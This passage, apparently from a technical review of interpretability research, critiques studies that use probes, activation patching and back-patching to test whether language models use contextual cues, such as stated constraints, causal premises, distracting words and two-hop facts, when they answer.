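The appendix contains a hint of this. It lists probe accuracy for one more layer than each model has, so "layer 0" is presumably the final token's starting vector, which depends only on that token. If every prompt ended with the same token, a probe on this vector would perform at chance. It reached 59.5% in Qwen and 56.0% in GPT-OSS, so the last token seems to differ between the two kinds of prompt often enough to raise accuracy. In GPT-OSS, accuracy was already 87.5% at layer 4, close to its peak. That is early for a model to have worked out an unstated requirement, but not for it to have registered which words the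 prompt contains. Qwen's accuracy rose more gradually, from 81.5% at layer 4 to its peak at layer 27.

A baseline that uses only the words would show how much the hidden states add. *Structured but Silent* (2026) compares probes on the final prompt token with baseline classifiers that use vocabulary or sentence embeddings, including on queries with misleading surface cues.

Even with better pairs, the probe might detect only the user's stated goal. The user wants to wash the car in the Active prompt and wants a gift card in the Removed prompt. A state that recorded only this goal would let a probe tell the prompts apart perfectly, even if the model had never inferred that the car must come along, so the knowledge condition doesn't establish that the model made this inference. Training the probe on some kinds of constraint and testing it on others would help, because the probe couldn't then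 rely on particular goals.

The symmetry condition doesn't rule out a probe that relies on wording either. Such a probe could be about equally accurate on Active and Removed prompts.

### A weak correlation and a strong patch

The routing test assumes that if a model uses the constraint, a higher probe score will go with a larger log-odds gap. But scenarios also differ in how attractive the two options are for other reasons. Let $b_i$ be the model's leaning towards the constraint-respecting option in scenario *i* before the constraint has any effect, and suppose the constraint adds *c* nats whenever it applies:

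$$g_i = b_i + c\,x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if the constraint applies and 0 if it doesn't. If half the prompts have the constraint and the leanings have standard deviation $\sigma$, the ordinary correlation between $x$ and $g$ is

$$\rho = \frac{c/2}{\sqrt{c^2/4 + \sigma^2}}$$

With $c = 2$ and $\sigma = 8$, the correlation is about 0.12, close to Qwen's figure, even though the constraint moves every answer by 2 nats. These values are made up, and the researchers used rank correlation, but the same problem would arise. Comparing the two versions of each scenario would cancel $b_i$ and measure $c$ directly.

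Measuring the gap in favour of the right answer creates another difficulty. A model that used the constraint perfectly would have a positive gap on both Active and Removed prompts, so its gap might not correlate with the probe's score across the two kinds. If only Active prompts were compared, the probe's score would probably vary less, because the constraint applies in all of them.

The two tests of use also rank the models in opposite orders. Qwen responded to the patch and GPT-OSS didn't, even though GPT-OSS had the stronger correlation. GPT-OSS's best layer reached 0.302, which the paper counts as below the threshold of 0.30. Part of the explanation may be that the patch replaced the whole state rather than only the direction the probe had found, so Qwen's answers may have changed because of something the probe doesn't read. Probes can also miss information that matters. *Effectiveness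 of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites experiments by Nadaf in which certain vectors steered the output in 5 of 72 combinations of task and model where the logit lens, a tuned lens and a two-layer probe had all failed to decode the answer.

Qwen's large response to the patch is good evidence that its later layers can use a state from a prompt that spells out the constraint. But it is weak evidence that the state in the Active prompt already contained the constraint, because a model that had never worked out that the car must be at the car wash would also benefit from the patch. Showing that the original run had the information and didn't use it would require patching in a state from that same run, as in back-patching.

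The average also does not show how many answers the patch corrected. Before the patch, Qwen already favoured the right answer on Active prompts by 1.40 nats on average, and the patch raised this to 7.78. Qwen's accuracy on Active prompts was 76%, so the 100 scenarios included many that it gets right without the patch.

The small effect on Removed prompts is the best reason to think that the patch carried more than an answer such as "drive". But this check works only if both prompts offer the same options, and HOB's rewrites don't always do so. In the gun safe pair, the Removed prompt doesn't mention hiring movers, so a transplanted preference for movers might not show up in its gap. Large changes in opposite directions could also cancel out in the average. Repeating the patch on the checked pairs would address the mismatched options, and using Explicit states from unrelated scenarios would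 show how much of the 6.38 nats depends on the particular constraint.

### A patch that changed nothing

It is puzzling that the patch had no effect in GPT-OSS-20B, because it was applied so late. Only a few layers remain after layer 20, so replacing the final token's state should have moved the log-odds gap most of the way to the donor's gap, whether or not the state contained anything about a constraint. The remaining layers could have restored the original answer by attending to the recipient prompt again, but there were few of them to do it.

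The simplest explanation is that the donor's average gap was about the same as the recipient's. Stating the constraint would then not have changed the model's preference at that position, so the patch could not transfer a different answer. However, when GPT-OSS-20B writes a full reply, stating the constraint raises its accuracy from 77% to 94%.

The position at which the researchers measured the gap may resolve this. According to the appendix, they took the answer's probabilities from the last token of the prompt, where they also applied the patch. GPT-OSS models begin their replies with a marker that opens their reasoning, so at that point the model is not about to write "walk" or "drive". In *The Model Says Walk*, by contrast, Li and colleagues added the word "Final:" to the start of the reply so that an answer would come next. Measured that way, GPT-OSS-20B's answers about the car wash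 were on average 2.0 nats closer to "drive" than its answers about the coffee shop, so the goal did affect its choice.

The null result may therefore show only that the model had not yet formed an answer at that point. This explanation is also an inference, and reporting the donor's own gap would test it. It fits Qwen3-14B less well, because that model also reasons before answering by default but did respond to the patch. Li, Krishnan and Padman suggest that patching several layers of GPT-OSS at once might work, but this wouldn't help if the donor's own answer was no different.

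### Prompts that raise the constraint everywhere

The routing view predicts that better prompts won't fix the problem. Li, Krishnan and Padman tested this on ten models with the same four kinds of instruction as the revision of *The Model Says Walk*, such as an instruction to list the necessary conditions first. On average, the instructions raised accuracy on Active prompts by only 1 to 4 points and lowered it on Removed prompts by 42 to 48. Models mentioned the constraint in about 30 to 50% of replies without the instructions and in 84 to 96% with them. The researchers conclude that prompting makes models mention the constraint whether or not it applies.

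Raising four models' reasoning budget from 256 to 16,000 tokens made little difference. At every budget, they got 78 to 89% of Active prompts right but at most 22% of Removed prompts. The budget did not vary this much for every model, because DeepSeek R1 has no budget setting and the interface for Claude raises any budget below 1,024 tokens to 1,024.

The losses on Removed prompts are too large to accept as reported. The reasoning-sweep table lists an accuracy of −0.02 for Claude Opus 4.6 at the largest budget, which is impossible. On the checked pairs, where a program read each model's choice, telling Claude Opus 4.6 to think step by step lowered its selectivity by 0.013. The August paper reports a 40-point fall in its accuracy on Removed prompts. Even on HOB, Li and colleagues found that listing the necessary conditions raised GPT-5.4's strict accuracy on Removed prompts from 58.9% to 70.9%.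 The August paper reports a 45-point fall in accuracy for the same model and instruction.

Grading errors are a likely cause. The later experiment on judges showed that a judge given the constraint can reject correct answers to Removed prompts. If that happened here, the judge could have marked a reply wrong for discussing the constraint and correctly dismissing it. The test for mentions was also loose, because any reply that shared two content words with the description of the constraint counted. A reply about a car wash could easily do that without saying that the car has to be there.

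Instructions barely improved selectivity on the checked pairs, which still supports part of the prediction. But that result would also fit a model that never computed when the constraint applies, so it doesn't favour the routing view in particular.

### Causal questions answered against the evidence

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, report a similar mismatch on causal questions. They used 80 questions in which the prompt contradicts common sense, for example by stipulating that smoking prevents lung cancer. Across nine models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, a linear probe on the last prompt token recovered the causal direction with 97 to 100% accuracy, but the models' yes/no answers were right only 35 to 53% of the time.

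The probe's task was easier than it appears. The researchers paired each question about whether one thing causes another with the reverse question, and they acknowledge that the probe's label was partly confounded with the question's format. A probe could therefore do well by detecting the question's direction rather than which answer the evidence supports. Their control task doesn't rule this out, because it gave a question and its reverse the same random label. A probe trained on one wording also averaged only 67% on four other wordings, and sometimes did no better than chance.

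Ding and Zhang therefore base their claim on a more careful set, which separates direct causes from common causes and correlations. On this set, the probe on Qwen2.5-14B and the model's own answers were both right every time, so the gap between state and answer disappeared in the test best able to establish it. One exception was Mistral-7B, which answered some questions wrongly under a terser wording while the probe remained accurate.

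Accuracy also depended heavily on the question. Qwen2.5-7B was right 26% of the time when asked plainly whether one thing caused another, and 99% of the time when asked to choose between two arrows pointing in opposite directions. The model can evidently extract the causal direction from the prompt, but its success on the second question doesn't show that it did so when it got the first one wrong.

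#### Patching the last block

For 42 questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered wrongly, the researchers also replaced the final token's state with one from a common-sense question that the model had answered correctly. This corrected 24 of the 42 answers, compared with 13 when the state came from a random question and none when it was the question's own. They take this as evidence that the substituted state was causally sufficient to correct those answers.

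Patching at layer 27, the model's last block, transplanted the donor's answer. The patch therefore succeeded only when that answer was also the right one for the recipient, such as when both were "yes". The researchers had matched most donors by causal structure, but not by answer. The 24 successes are the pairs that happened to share a right answer, and a donor question about any subject would have worked as well if the model had given it that same answer.

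A patch at this layer can't test integration, because the model has already integrated the context by then. The same problem affects another of their tests, which removed the main direction separating pairs of opposite questions at layer 27. This reduced the difference between the model's predictions for the two questions by 96%, but removing most of the difference between two final states usually makes the predictions similar.

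### Comparing the probe with the log-odds gap

Finding that a probe is accurate while the model's answers are not doesn't show where the information was lost. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, narrow this down by also measuring the yes/no log-odds gap. They gave Qwen3-0.6B 1,200 sets of premises, each with a proposed conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the conclusions were valid, but the model answered "yes" every time.

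A linear probe nevertheless scored a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96% of the time (chance is 50%) on forms of argument absent from its training. Its accuracy was still 90% when the invalid conclusions used almost exactly the same words as the valid ones. A baseline that measured word overlap reached 76%, so wording explains only part of the result. This is much stronger evidence of readable information than a probe on loosely matched prompts can give.

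The log-odds gap separated valid from invalid conclusions almost as well, at 89%, so the information had reached the output step. The model answered "yes" every time because the gap was positive for both valid and invalid conclusions, averaging 4.6 standard deviations above zero. When the researchers counted an answer as "yes" only if the gap exceeded a fitted threshold, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Adding four worked examples to the prompt moved the average gap to about zero and raised accuracy to 82%.

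When a model's answers are no better than guessing, the comparison separates three cases:

| Probe | Log-odds gap | What happened to the information |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | It reached the output, but a constant preference hid it |
| Accurate | Near chance | It was readable, but didn't reach the output |
| Near chance | Near chance | No linear probe found it |

Only the middle row fits the claim that context is encoded but not used. In the logic task, the probe's advantage over the log-odds gap was 7.6 points in the smallest model and 0.8 points in an 8-billion-parameter one. The advantage was larger in a task about an ant that takes a few steps on a grid, where the probe distinguished the ant's true final position from a false one 70% of the time, compared with 59% for the log-odds gap. Some information that a probe can read does not reach the output, but comparing probes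 only with the model's answers can greatly exaggerate how much.

A probe's failure to find information doesn't prove that the information is absent. *Input Pathways Shape Few-Shot, Not Zero-Shot, Binding in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes small models whose code gives every combination of features a different state, so no information is lost, but a nonlinear decoder recovered the features only 56% of the time. The paper does not call the information "present but unused", since it may be too hard to extract.

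Probes also don't always predict a model's behaviour better than its own answers do. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), probes on the last token predicted which ingredients a model would avoid in a dish. The best probe was 83.8% accurate, against 77.4% for guessing from how often the model avoided each ingredient. Asking the model which ingredients it would use was 87.8% accurate.

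### Probing only the failed runs

Most of these studies ran their probes on all prompts, including those the model got right. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* provides more direct evidence, because it probed only runs the model got wrong. In one task, the prompt assigned one word to KEY1 and another to KEY2, with hundreds of filler tokens after each, and then asked for the value of KEY1. Qwen2.5-3B usually gave a wrong word. A linear probe on the last-layer states of those failed runs identified the right word 74% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing among about 50 candidates.

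The right word was clearly readable at the final token, which rules out the simplest explanation, that it never got there. But the state may not have recorded which word belonged to KEY1. If the wrong answer was usually KEY2's word, as a bias towards recent text would produce, a probe could succeed by finding both words in the state and picking the one the output favoured less, even if the model had lost the link between words and keys. Testing the probe on runs that the model got right would help, because in those runs the output favours the right word.

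With 1,024 filler tokens, restating the assignment every 128 tokens raised the model's score from 0 to 399 out of 400. The model could therefore use the assignment when a copy was close to the question. But the extra copies also gave the final token new states to attend to, so the improvement doesn't show whether the model had originally failed to use the word or failed to keep track of which key it belonged to.

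## The view that context is used but outweighed by a stronger cue

A model can use the context when it answers and still get the answer wrong, because another cue affects the answer more. In John's case, the fishing trip would move the model towards "no", but the usual link between banks and cash machines would have a larger effect towards "yes".

Since the log-odds gap is a sum of contributions from the model's components, we can also picture it as a sum over sources of evidence. In a made-up example, the model's general tendency to answer "yes" adds 0.5 nats, the association between "bank" and "ATM" adds 3.0, and the fishing trip subtracts 2.0:

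$$g = 0.5 + 3.0 - 2.0 = 1.5$$

The model then gives "yes" a probability of 82%. Without the fishing trip, the gap would be 3.5 nats and the probability 97%, so the model has used the cue in the right direction. If the question were whether John can change a banknote, which has a weaker link to banks, the association might add only 1.0 nat. The gap would then be −0.5 nats, and the model would correctly answer "no", even though it had read "fishing" in the same way.

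In a real model, the contributions of individual words are harder to separate. An attention head may read a state that already combines "bank" with "fishing", so its output depends on both words.

### How this differs from context that the model doesn't use

Let *r* be the strength of the rival cue, *c* the effect of the right cue and *b* the model's general tendency. Let *x* be 1 if the prompt contains the right cue and 0 if it doesn't. On the additive account,

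$$g = b + r - c\,x$$

If the model doesn't use the context, *c* is zero, and stating the cue more strongly has no effect. If the rival outweighs the context, *c* is positive, and weakening the rival changes the gap smoothly until the answer switches to "no" at $r = c - b$.

Weakening the rival isn't a sufficient test, because a model that ignores the cue also moves towards "no" as *r* falls. A more informative test compares prompts with and without the cue at each strength of the rival. Li and colleagues did this by varying the distance, and found that the goal of washing the car shifted the answer towards "drive" by a roughly constant amount across distances.

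Wu and colleagues call the influence of the stated distance "salience bias", but they also describe the models as completely ignoring the need to bring the car. The sweeps are evidence that the models don't completely ignore the goal. However, a loose association between washing a car and driving could produce the same shift, so the sweeps don't show that the models inferred the need to bring the car.

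### Recalling a fact or copying a false one

Researchers have studied such competition most closely where a prompt contradicts something the model learned in training, as in Lepori and colleagues' prompts about renamed capitals. In an early example, *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", which a model can continue with "Google" from the prompt or "Apple" from memory. GPT-2 Small favored the word from the prompt in 96% of 10,000 cases, and Pythia-6.9B did so in about 70%.

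In GPT-2, two attention heads, one in each of the last two layers, accounted for about 70% of the total push towards the fact. Both attended mainly to "Google", and they favoured "Apple" by lowering the score of "Google". Multiplying the attention weight from the final token to "Google" by five in these two heads raised the share of factual answers from 4% to 50%. The same change to three heads in Pythia raised it from 30% to 50%. Extra attention to the false word therefore made the models less likely to repeat it.

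The edit shows that the lower-ranked answer was often close enough to come first once the higher-ranked one was weakened. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the main findings but narrows their scope. In the original data, GPT-2 ranked the fact first in only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts even without the false statement. On a properly filtered set, the edit still raised the share of factual answers from 5% to 46%. But most of the gain came from topics such as cars and computers, where the product's name often contains the answer, as in "Honda Aviator". In Llama-3.1-8B, comparable edits raised the share only from 15% to 22%.

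Rewording the prompt alone was as effective as editing the heads. When Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the repeated sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?", GPT-2 gave the fact in 50% of cases. The repeated sentence had strengthened the tendency to copy the false claim, and weakening that tendency allowed the model to give the fact, as the additive account predicts. Combining the question with the head edit nearly eliminated the false answers, but for more than 1,300 of the 4,329 prompts the model then produced a word that was neither the fact nor the false claim.

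If stored facts and context compete by degree, a model should also resist false context more when it is more certain of the fact. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) found little sign of this in four of five models. Those four followed the context in 97 to 100% of cases when their stored knowledge was uncertain and in 94 to 99% when it was certain. With rates this close to 100%, a real effect could look small. For instance, a fall from 97% to 94% lowers the log-odds of following the context by about 0.7 nats.

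### A direction that selects the source

The model may also adjust how much weight it gives each source, which a sum of fixed contributions leaves out. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for a part of the hidden state that makes this adjustment. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct prompts with a false statement ("The capital of France is London"), a question about it and an instruction either to ignore the context or to rely only on it. A pair of prompts differing in this instruction counted as correct only if the model answered "Paris" when told to ignore the context and "London" when told to rely on it. After fine-tuning on this task, the model got 95% of pairs right.

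The researchers then patched attention outputs at the final token between the two prompts of a pair. Patching layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer. In the state after layer 16, they trained a single direction, a vector *u* of length 1, so that exchanging only the component along *u* would switch the answer too. To steer the model, they removed the instruction from the prompt and set that component to a fixed value *k*:

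$$\tilde{h} = h - (u \cdot h)\,u + k\,u$$

With *k* = 6 the model tended to follow the context, and with *k* = −6 it tended to answer from memory. This steering got 83% of pairs right. The two values were the same for every question, so the edit must have affected which source the later layers used, rather than transplanting "Paris" or "London". This fits the timing, because the answer from the context became likely only after layer 24.

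The direction also worked in the original instruct model, with 73% of pairs right, and in the base model when the prompt included ten worked examples, so it wasn't just a product of fine-tuning. Without examples, the base model got none right. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B. They also found that models that performed better on the task separated the two instructions more clearly along the direction, with a correlation of 0.91. This makes it less likely that their search found a pathway that models don't normally use.

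In the additive account, the direction changes the sizes of *r* and *c* before the model adds them. It is unclear how far this applies to the John and car wash prompts, because they contain no instruction about which source to trust, and because the models handled context better when they could copy the answer from it than when they had to reason from it.

Later work suggests that the roles of heads are less stable than this single direction. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) found heads that contribute to both the contextual answer and the remembered one. According to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), that research also showed that heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly, and that the effects of several interventions don't always add up. Contributions measured on one prompt may therefore be wrong for a similar one.

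### Context that prevents recall

Context can also determine the answer by preventing the model from recalling the fact. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, tested models that accept images as well as text. A prompt contained a false written claim, for example about the country a building is in, followed by a question about the building, which appeared either by name or in a picture. The tests included only buildings, people and artworks that the model could identify and whose true facts it could recall.

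On the country question, Gemma-3-12B gave the remembered answer in 2% of cases when given the building's name and in 83% when given a picture. The difference varied greatly between models and questions, and it was almost zero for the larger Gemma-3-27B on this question.

The researchers measured the log-probability of the remembered answer minus that of the contextual answer. This margin rose sharply when they blocked attention from a name's tokens to the false claim. They then blocked attention again but restored the outputs of the MLPs at those tokens to their values from the normal run, and most of the increase disappeared. The context therefore had its effect largely by changing those MLPs' outputs.

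Paraselli and colleagues conclude that the context normally suppresses recall at the name. Removing the MLP outputs made little difference for names, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that the restored outputs carried the contextual answer themselves. With pictures, removing the MLP outputs moved the margin towards the contextual answer, so the MLPs were still supplying the remembered fact.

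The researchers attribute the difference to timing. The model recognizes a pictured building only at later layers, so the false claim can't suppress recall early enough. At the output, this looks like a strong memory outweighing the context, but the memory is strong because the context acted too late to weaken it. Both explanations can therefore be true of the same error.

### Words that become likelier because they appeared

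A rival cue can be a single word that is neither a fact nor a plausible answer. *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that placing a random word such as "Promotion" before a factual question made the model more likely to answer with that word. The paper calls this effect contextual entrainment. Any token that has appeared in the prompt becomes more likely, whether or not it is relevant. This differs from the better-known copying of repeated sequences, in which the model copies a token only when the words that came before it appear again.

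In Llama-3.1-8B, the random word's logit rose from 3.2 to 7.2 on average, while the correct answer's fell from 16.7 to 15.5. The difference shrank from 13.5 to 8.3 nats, so the correct answer was still about 4,000 times as probable as the random word. A true statement about a related subject, such as "Japan is in Asia" before a question about Greece, left the correct answer with a smaller lead of 4.5 nats. It also slightly raised the correct answer's logit, perhaps because it indicated what kind of answer was needed. False statements of the same form produced more entrainment than true ones.

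#### Finding the heads

Niu and colleagues searched for the heads responsible by giving each of the model's *N* = 1,024 attention heads a switch that can set its output to zero. Trying every combination is impossible, so they used gradient descent to learn a probability $r_j$ of switching off each head *j*. In simplified form, the search minimizes

$$\left(z_{\text{distracting}} - z_{\text{correct}}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r_j$$

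The first term rewards a larger lead of the correct answer over the distracting word, and the second penalizes switching off many heads. A switch is either on or off, so the method uses a smooth approximation to compute gradients. Searching over all heads together lets it find groups that matter only in combination.

For questions about capital cities, the search selected 36 heads. An earlier sentence about another capital raised that capital's logit by 4.2 nats in the intact model, but by only 0.1 with the 36 heads off. Turning the heads off also increased the correct answer's lead from 7.7 to 13.2 nats, more than the 10.8 it had in the intact model with no distracting sentence. The search rewards any increase in the lead, so some of the chosen heads may have little to do with entrainment. The correct capital ranked first with or without the sentence, and with the heads on or off, so the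 rival contribution shown in this test did not cause errors.

The side effects on other abilities were small. With the heads turned off, the model still did simple arithmetic perfectly, and its accuracy at spelling correction and translation from examples fell by at most 3 percentage points. The figures for recalling other facts are harder to trust because, after the intervention, the share of answers in the top three is identical to the share in the top ten for all fifteen kinds of fact. This is probably an error in the table.

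The researchers ran the search five times on the same kind of question, and each run selected between 60 and 96 heads. For any two runs, only 32 to 55% of the heads selected by at least one were selected by both. The selected heads also varied between kinds of question, and the researchers concluded that entrainment heads are specific to the task.

#### Shared heads and additive effects

Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, revised that conclusion after testing 19 kinds of relation in the same model. They put a true but irrelevant fact before each question, as in "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", and kept only cases where the added fact reduced the correct answer's lead by at least 0.5 nats. They searched for heads once on a mixture of relations and once on each relation separately, selecting 80 each time.

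The mixed set shared about 33 heads on average with each separate set, compared with about 6 expected by chance. Switching off the mixed set restored 146% of the lost lead, slightly more than the 140% for sets found on the relation being tested. It also impaired the model's ability to complete ordinary facts less. A search on a single relation probably includes some heads that the model needs to recall that kind of fact.

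Zheng and Shi also divided the heads into three non-overlapping groups. Switching off the heads shared across all relations raised the lead by 2.9 nats, switching off those specific to a family of similar relations raised it by 1.0, and switching off those specific to one relation raised it by 1.2. A model that added these effects explained 57.2% of the variation in the results, and allowing for interactions raised this only to 57.8%. This is the best direct support for the additive account, but the groups all favour the distracting word, so it doesn't test whether the effects of a right cue and a rival are additive.

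*Better and Worse with Scale* (2026) found that entrainment grows with model size for some types of context and shrinks for others.

### Irrelevant text that weakens the right answer

Entrainment explains why the logit of a word from the prompt rises, but not why the logit of the right answer falls. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studied this fall in five models. Adding "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowered the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1 nats, although the added sentence suggests no other capital.

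They looked for heads that attended to the irrelevant text and contributed less to the right answer when that text was present. They then split each head's output into a part *P* from the irrelevant text and a part *U* from everything else. *P* made words such as "computers" more likely but had almost no direct effect on "Berlin". The drop in the heads' contribution to "Berlin" came from *U*, mainly from the words of the question. This is probably because attention to "computers" leaves less attention for "Germany". Neutral filler text produced much of the same drop, which supports this explanation.

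The researchers next blocked these heads at the final token from attending to the added text. If a head had been giving it a share *a* of its attention, the output changes from $P + U$ to

$$\frac{U}{1-a}$$

With *a* = 0.4, the block removes *P* and multiplies the rest by about 1.7. Blocking about ten heads in each of four models recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to irrelevant text on arithmetic problems and reading questions. Blocking twenty heads, including some that also retrieve useful context, recovered only 31%. None of the twenty highest-scoring heads was among the entrainment heads, so promoting the wrong word and weakening the right one seem to be largely separate processes.

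Kukreja and colleagues also moved the heads' outputs gradually from their values with the irrelevant text to their values without it, and the right answer recovered gradually. This is weak evidence for the outweighing view, even though that view predicts a smooth return. A transformer's output changes continuously with its hidden states, so a gradual edit would usually have a gradual effect under the other views too.

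The loss in *U* is harder to explain with a simple sum, because adding one piece of text changes the contribution of another. In John's question, a distractor could reduce the effect of "fishing" without favouring "yes". An association no stronger than before would then outweigh the cue.

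## Whether returning later states to earlier layers repairs answers

Suppose the state of "bank" comes to represent a riverside only at layer 25, after attention has stopped carrying information from it to the tokens of John's question. Copying that state back to layer 10 should then correct the answer. This kind of back-patching often worked in Lepori and colleagues' experiments, even when they froze the copied state to prevent extra processing.

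A returned state has less to correct if the model failed for a reason other than late integration. If "bank" comes before "fishing", none of the states at "bank" contains the cue, so there is nothing useful to copy. If later layers don't use the cue, or a stronger association outweighs it, the cue arrived in time. Returning a state might still help in these two cases, because the cue would pass again through layers that could use it, or would count twice in the total that decides the answer. A repaired answer therefore supports the late-integration view only if neither the extra processing nor the cue's added weight explains the repair.

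### Questions that chain two facts

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) introduced back-patching to study questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to identify the performer, John Lennon (the bridge entity), and then recall his spouse, Yoko Ono. The prompt contains no separate context, but the model needs the bridge entity before it can take the next step, just as it needs the riverside sense of "bank".

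The researchers built 82,020 such questions from Wikidata. For each of six models, they excluded the questions that the model could answer even when part of the question was missing, as in "The spouse of Imagine is". They counted a question as a failure only if the model knew both facts separately but answered the combined question incorrectly.

They then used Patchscopes on the last token of "Imagine" and on the final token, "is". They recovered the bridge from "Imagine" in 41 to 78% of cases, mostly from early layers. On questions the model answered correctly, they recovered the answer from the final token in 71 to 86% of cases, on average from later layers. Attention knockout and other readings of the states suggested that information passed between the two tokens mainly in the middle layers.

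This evidence suggests that the model resolves the first hop in its lower layers and the second in its upper layers. Biran and colleagues propose that failures occur when the model resolves the bridge entity too late, when the remaining layers no longer hold the fact needed for the second hop. In the race that Lepori and colleagues describe, by contrast, the question's tokens read a state that is still unfinished, whereas here the bridge entity may be fully resolved but have too few suitable layers left to use it.

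The researchers also report that, in failures, the bridge generally appears later and information moves to the final token earlier, but the evidence for both differences is limited. The bridge appeared later in four of the six models, by at most three layers, and slightly earlier in the other two. To measure when information moved, they counted a knockout on correct answers only if it made the answer wrong, but on failures they counted it if it changed the generated text at all. The looser rule could by itself make the movement seem to start earlier.

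### Back-patching the failures

For each failed question, the researchers tried back-patching at "Imagine" and, separately, at the final token.

| Model | Layers | Failures tested | Layer where the bridge first appears (correct / failed) | Repaired at first-hop token | Repaired at final token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 351 | 8.9 / 9.1 | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 413 | 7.7 / 7.4 | 32% | 36% |
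| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 371 | 8.9 / 11.9 | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 595 | 27.1 / 29.2 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 202 | 5.4 / 4.9 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 372 | 5.0 / 6.3 | 63% | 62% |

A question counted as repaired if any pair of layers produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs and an 80-layer model has 3,160, so this search had even more chances to succeed than the one in Lepori and colleagues' study. Repairs by chance are rarer here because a random disturbance is less likely to produce "Yoko Ono" than "yes", but the researchers report no comparison with random noise or with states from unrelated questions. Every question that a model had originally answered correctly also stayed correct, but only in the sense that at least one pair of layers still produced the right answer.

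Models with longer delays did not have higher repair rates. In Pythia 6.9B, the bridge appeared no later in failures than in correct answers, yet back-patching at the first-hop token repaired 66% of the failures, the highest rate among the six models. LLaMA 3 8B had the longest delay and one of the lowest repair rates. Six models are too few to establish a pattern, but if late bridges caused the failures, repair rates should have been higher where the delay was longer.

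The repairs at the final token are also hard to attribute to timing. When Lepori and colleagues moved the state of "bank" to an earlier layer, later tokens could read it sooner, but no token of the question comes after the final one. If the final token's state were frozen between the two layers, as in their control, its states above those layers would be the same as without the patch, and so would the first token of the answer. The repairs at this position must therefore come from sending the state through some layers again. Biran and colleagues likewise write that the patch gives the model more time for the second hop and access to facts that only the lower layers may hold. This could help when the bridge arrives late, but it might also help a model that received the bridge on time and used it badly.

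The researchers also mapped which layers the successful patches used in LLaMA 2 13B. At the final token, these patches mostly moved a state from the upper layers to the lower ones, as expected if the second hop needed another attempt. At "Imagine", most took their state from the lower layers, around where the model resolves the first hop. The researchers suggest that this gives the model a better chance of solving that hop. If so, many of these repairs helped the model compute the bridge instead of delivering a finished one earlier. A frozen version of this patch would show how many repairs depend on timing alone.

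In their Patchscopes paper, Ghandeharioun and colleagues also corrected two-hop errors by rerouting hidden states, but they tested only 46 cases. With so few cases, an accuracy near 50% is uncertain by about 14 percentage points in either direction.

### Answers that appear before the intermediate fact

If models resolve one hop after another, the bridge should become readable before the answer. *Layer-Order Inversion* tested this in GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on questions of two to four hops, using the same Patchscopes setup as Biran and colleagues. On two-hop questions that Llama 3 answered correctly, the first bridge became readable at the question's subject at layer 4.6 on average, and the answer at the final token at layer 10.1. On four-hop questions, the answer became readable first, at layer 4.2, and the bridge at layer 5.6.

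Averages obscure some cases where the expected order is reversed, even among two-hop questions. When both the first bridge and the answer could be read, the answer appeared strictly earlier in 37% of two-hop questions, 46% of three-hop questions and 70% of four-hop questions.

The researchers propose that early MLPs recall many related facts at once, both at the subject and at later tokens, and that attention in deeper layers then picks out the answer, so the model doesn't work through the hops in strict order. An early trace of the answer at the final token can influence this choice. Back-patching, they argue, works by strengthening that trace when it is too weak in the lower layers. They didn't run any back-patching experiments, so this is a reinterpretation of Biran and colleagues' results.

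Some of the inversion may come from the method of reading the states. The researchers note that descriptions generated from shallow layers can be noisy and can include a common country or city by chance. When they kept only the 10% of descriptions most similar to the question, the answer's lead in Llama 3's four-hop questions shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.2 with one filter and 0.8 with another. In GPT-J, the answer came well after the first bridge on average, with or without filtering. When the final answer is a continent, there are also few possible answers, and the describing model may produce the right one by chance. Reading the states of the same question with a different subject would show how often this happens.

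The causal evidence doesn't fit the inversion well either. The researchers took single activations from a run in which they had added noise to the subject, put them into a normal run and measured the drop in the right answer's probability. In GPT-J, replacing shallow activations at the last few tokens caused a larger drop than replacing those at the subject, but in Llama 3 it caused a much smaller one. The shallow activations at the last tokens therefore mattered more in GPT-J, where the answer didn't appear before the first bridge on average.

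Both accounts can explain why the bridge is often readable early at the subject, why the answer becomes much more readable at the final token in deeper layers, and why the bridge and answer are harder to read in failed runs. Both also allow back-patching to work. An answer that appears before its bridge is evidence against a strict sequence only if the model uses that early trace. A model could form a weak association with the answer at layer 4, never use it, and still compute the answer from the bridge at layer 15.

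Frozen back-patching at the subject could help distinguish between the accounts. If models work through the hops in order, it should mainly repair questions in which the bridge appears late. If the problem is weak recall, repairs should depend on how strongly the lower layers recall the facts, regardless of the layer where the bridge appears.

### Models with a built-in path downwards

Back-patching needs a separate search for each question. In 2026, several groups gave models a permanent path from deep layers to shallow ones. One motive was Mozer and colleagues' argument about tracking changing situations.

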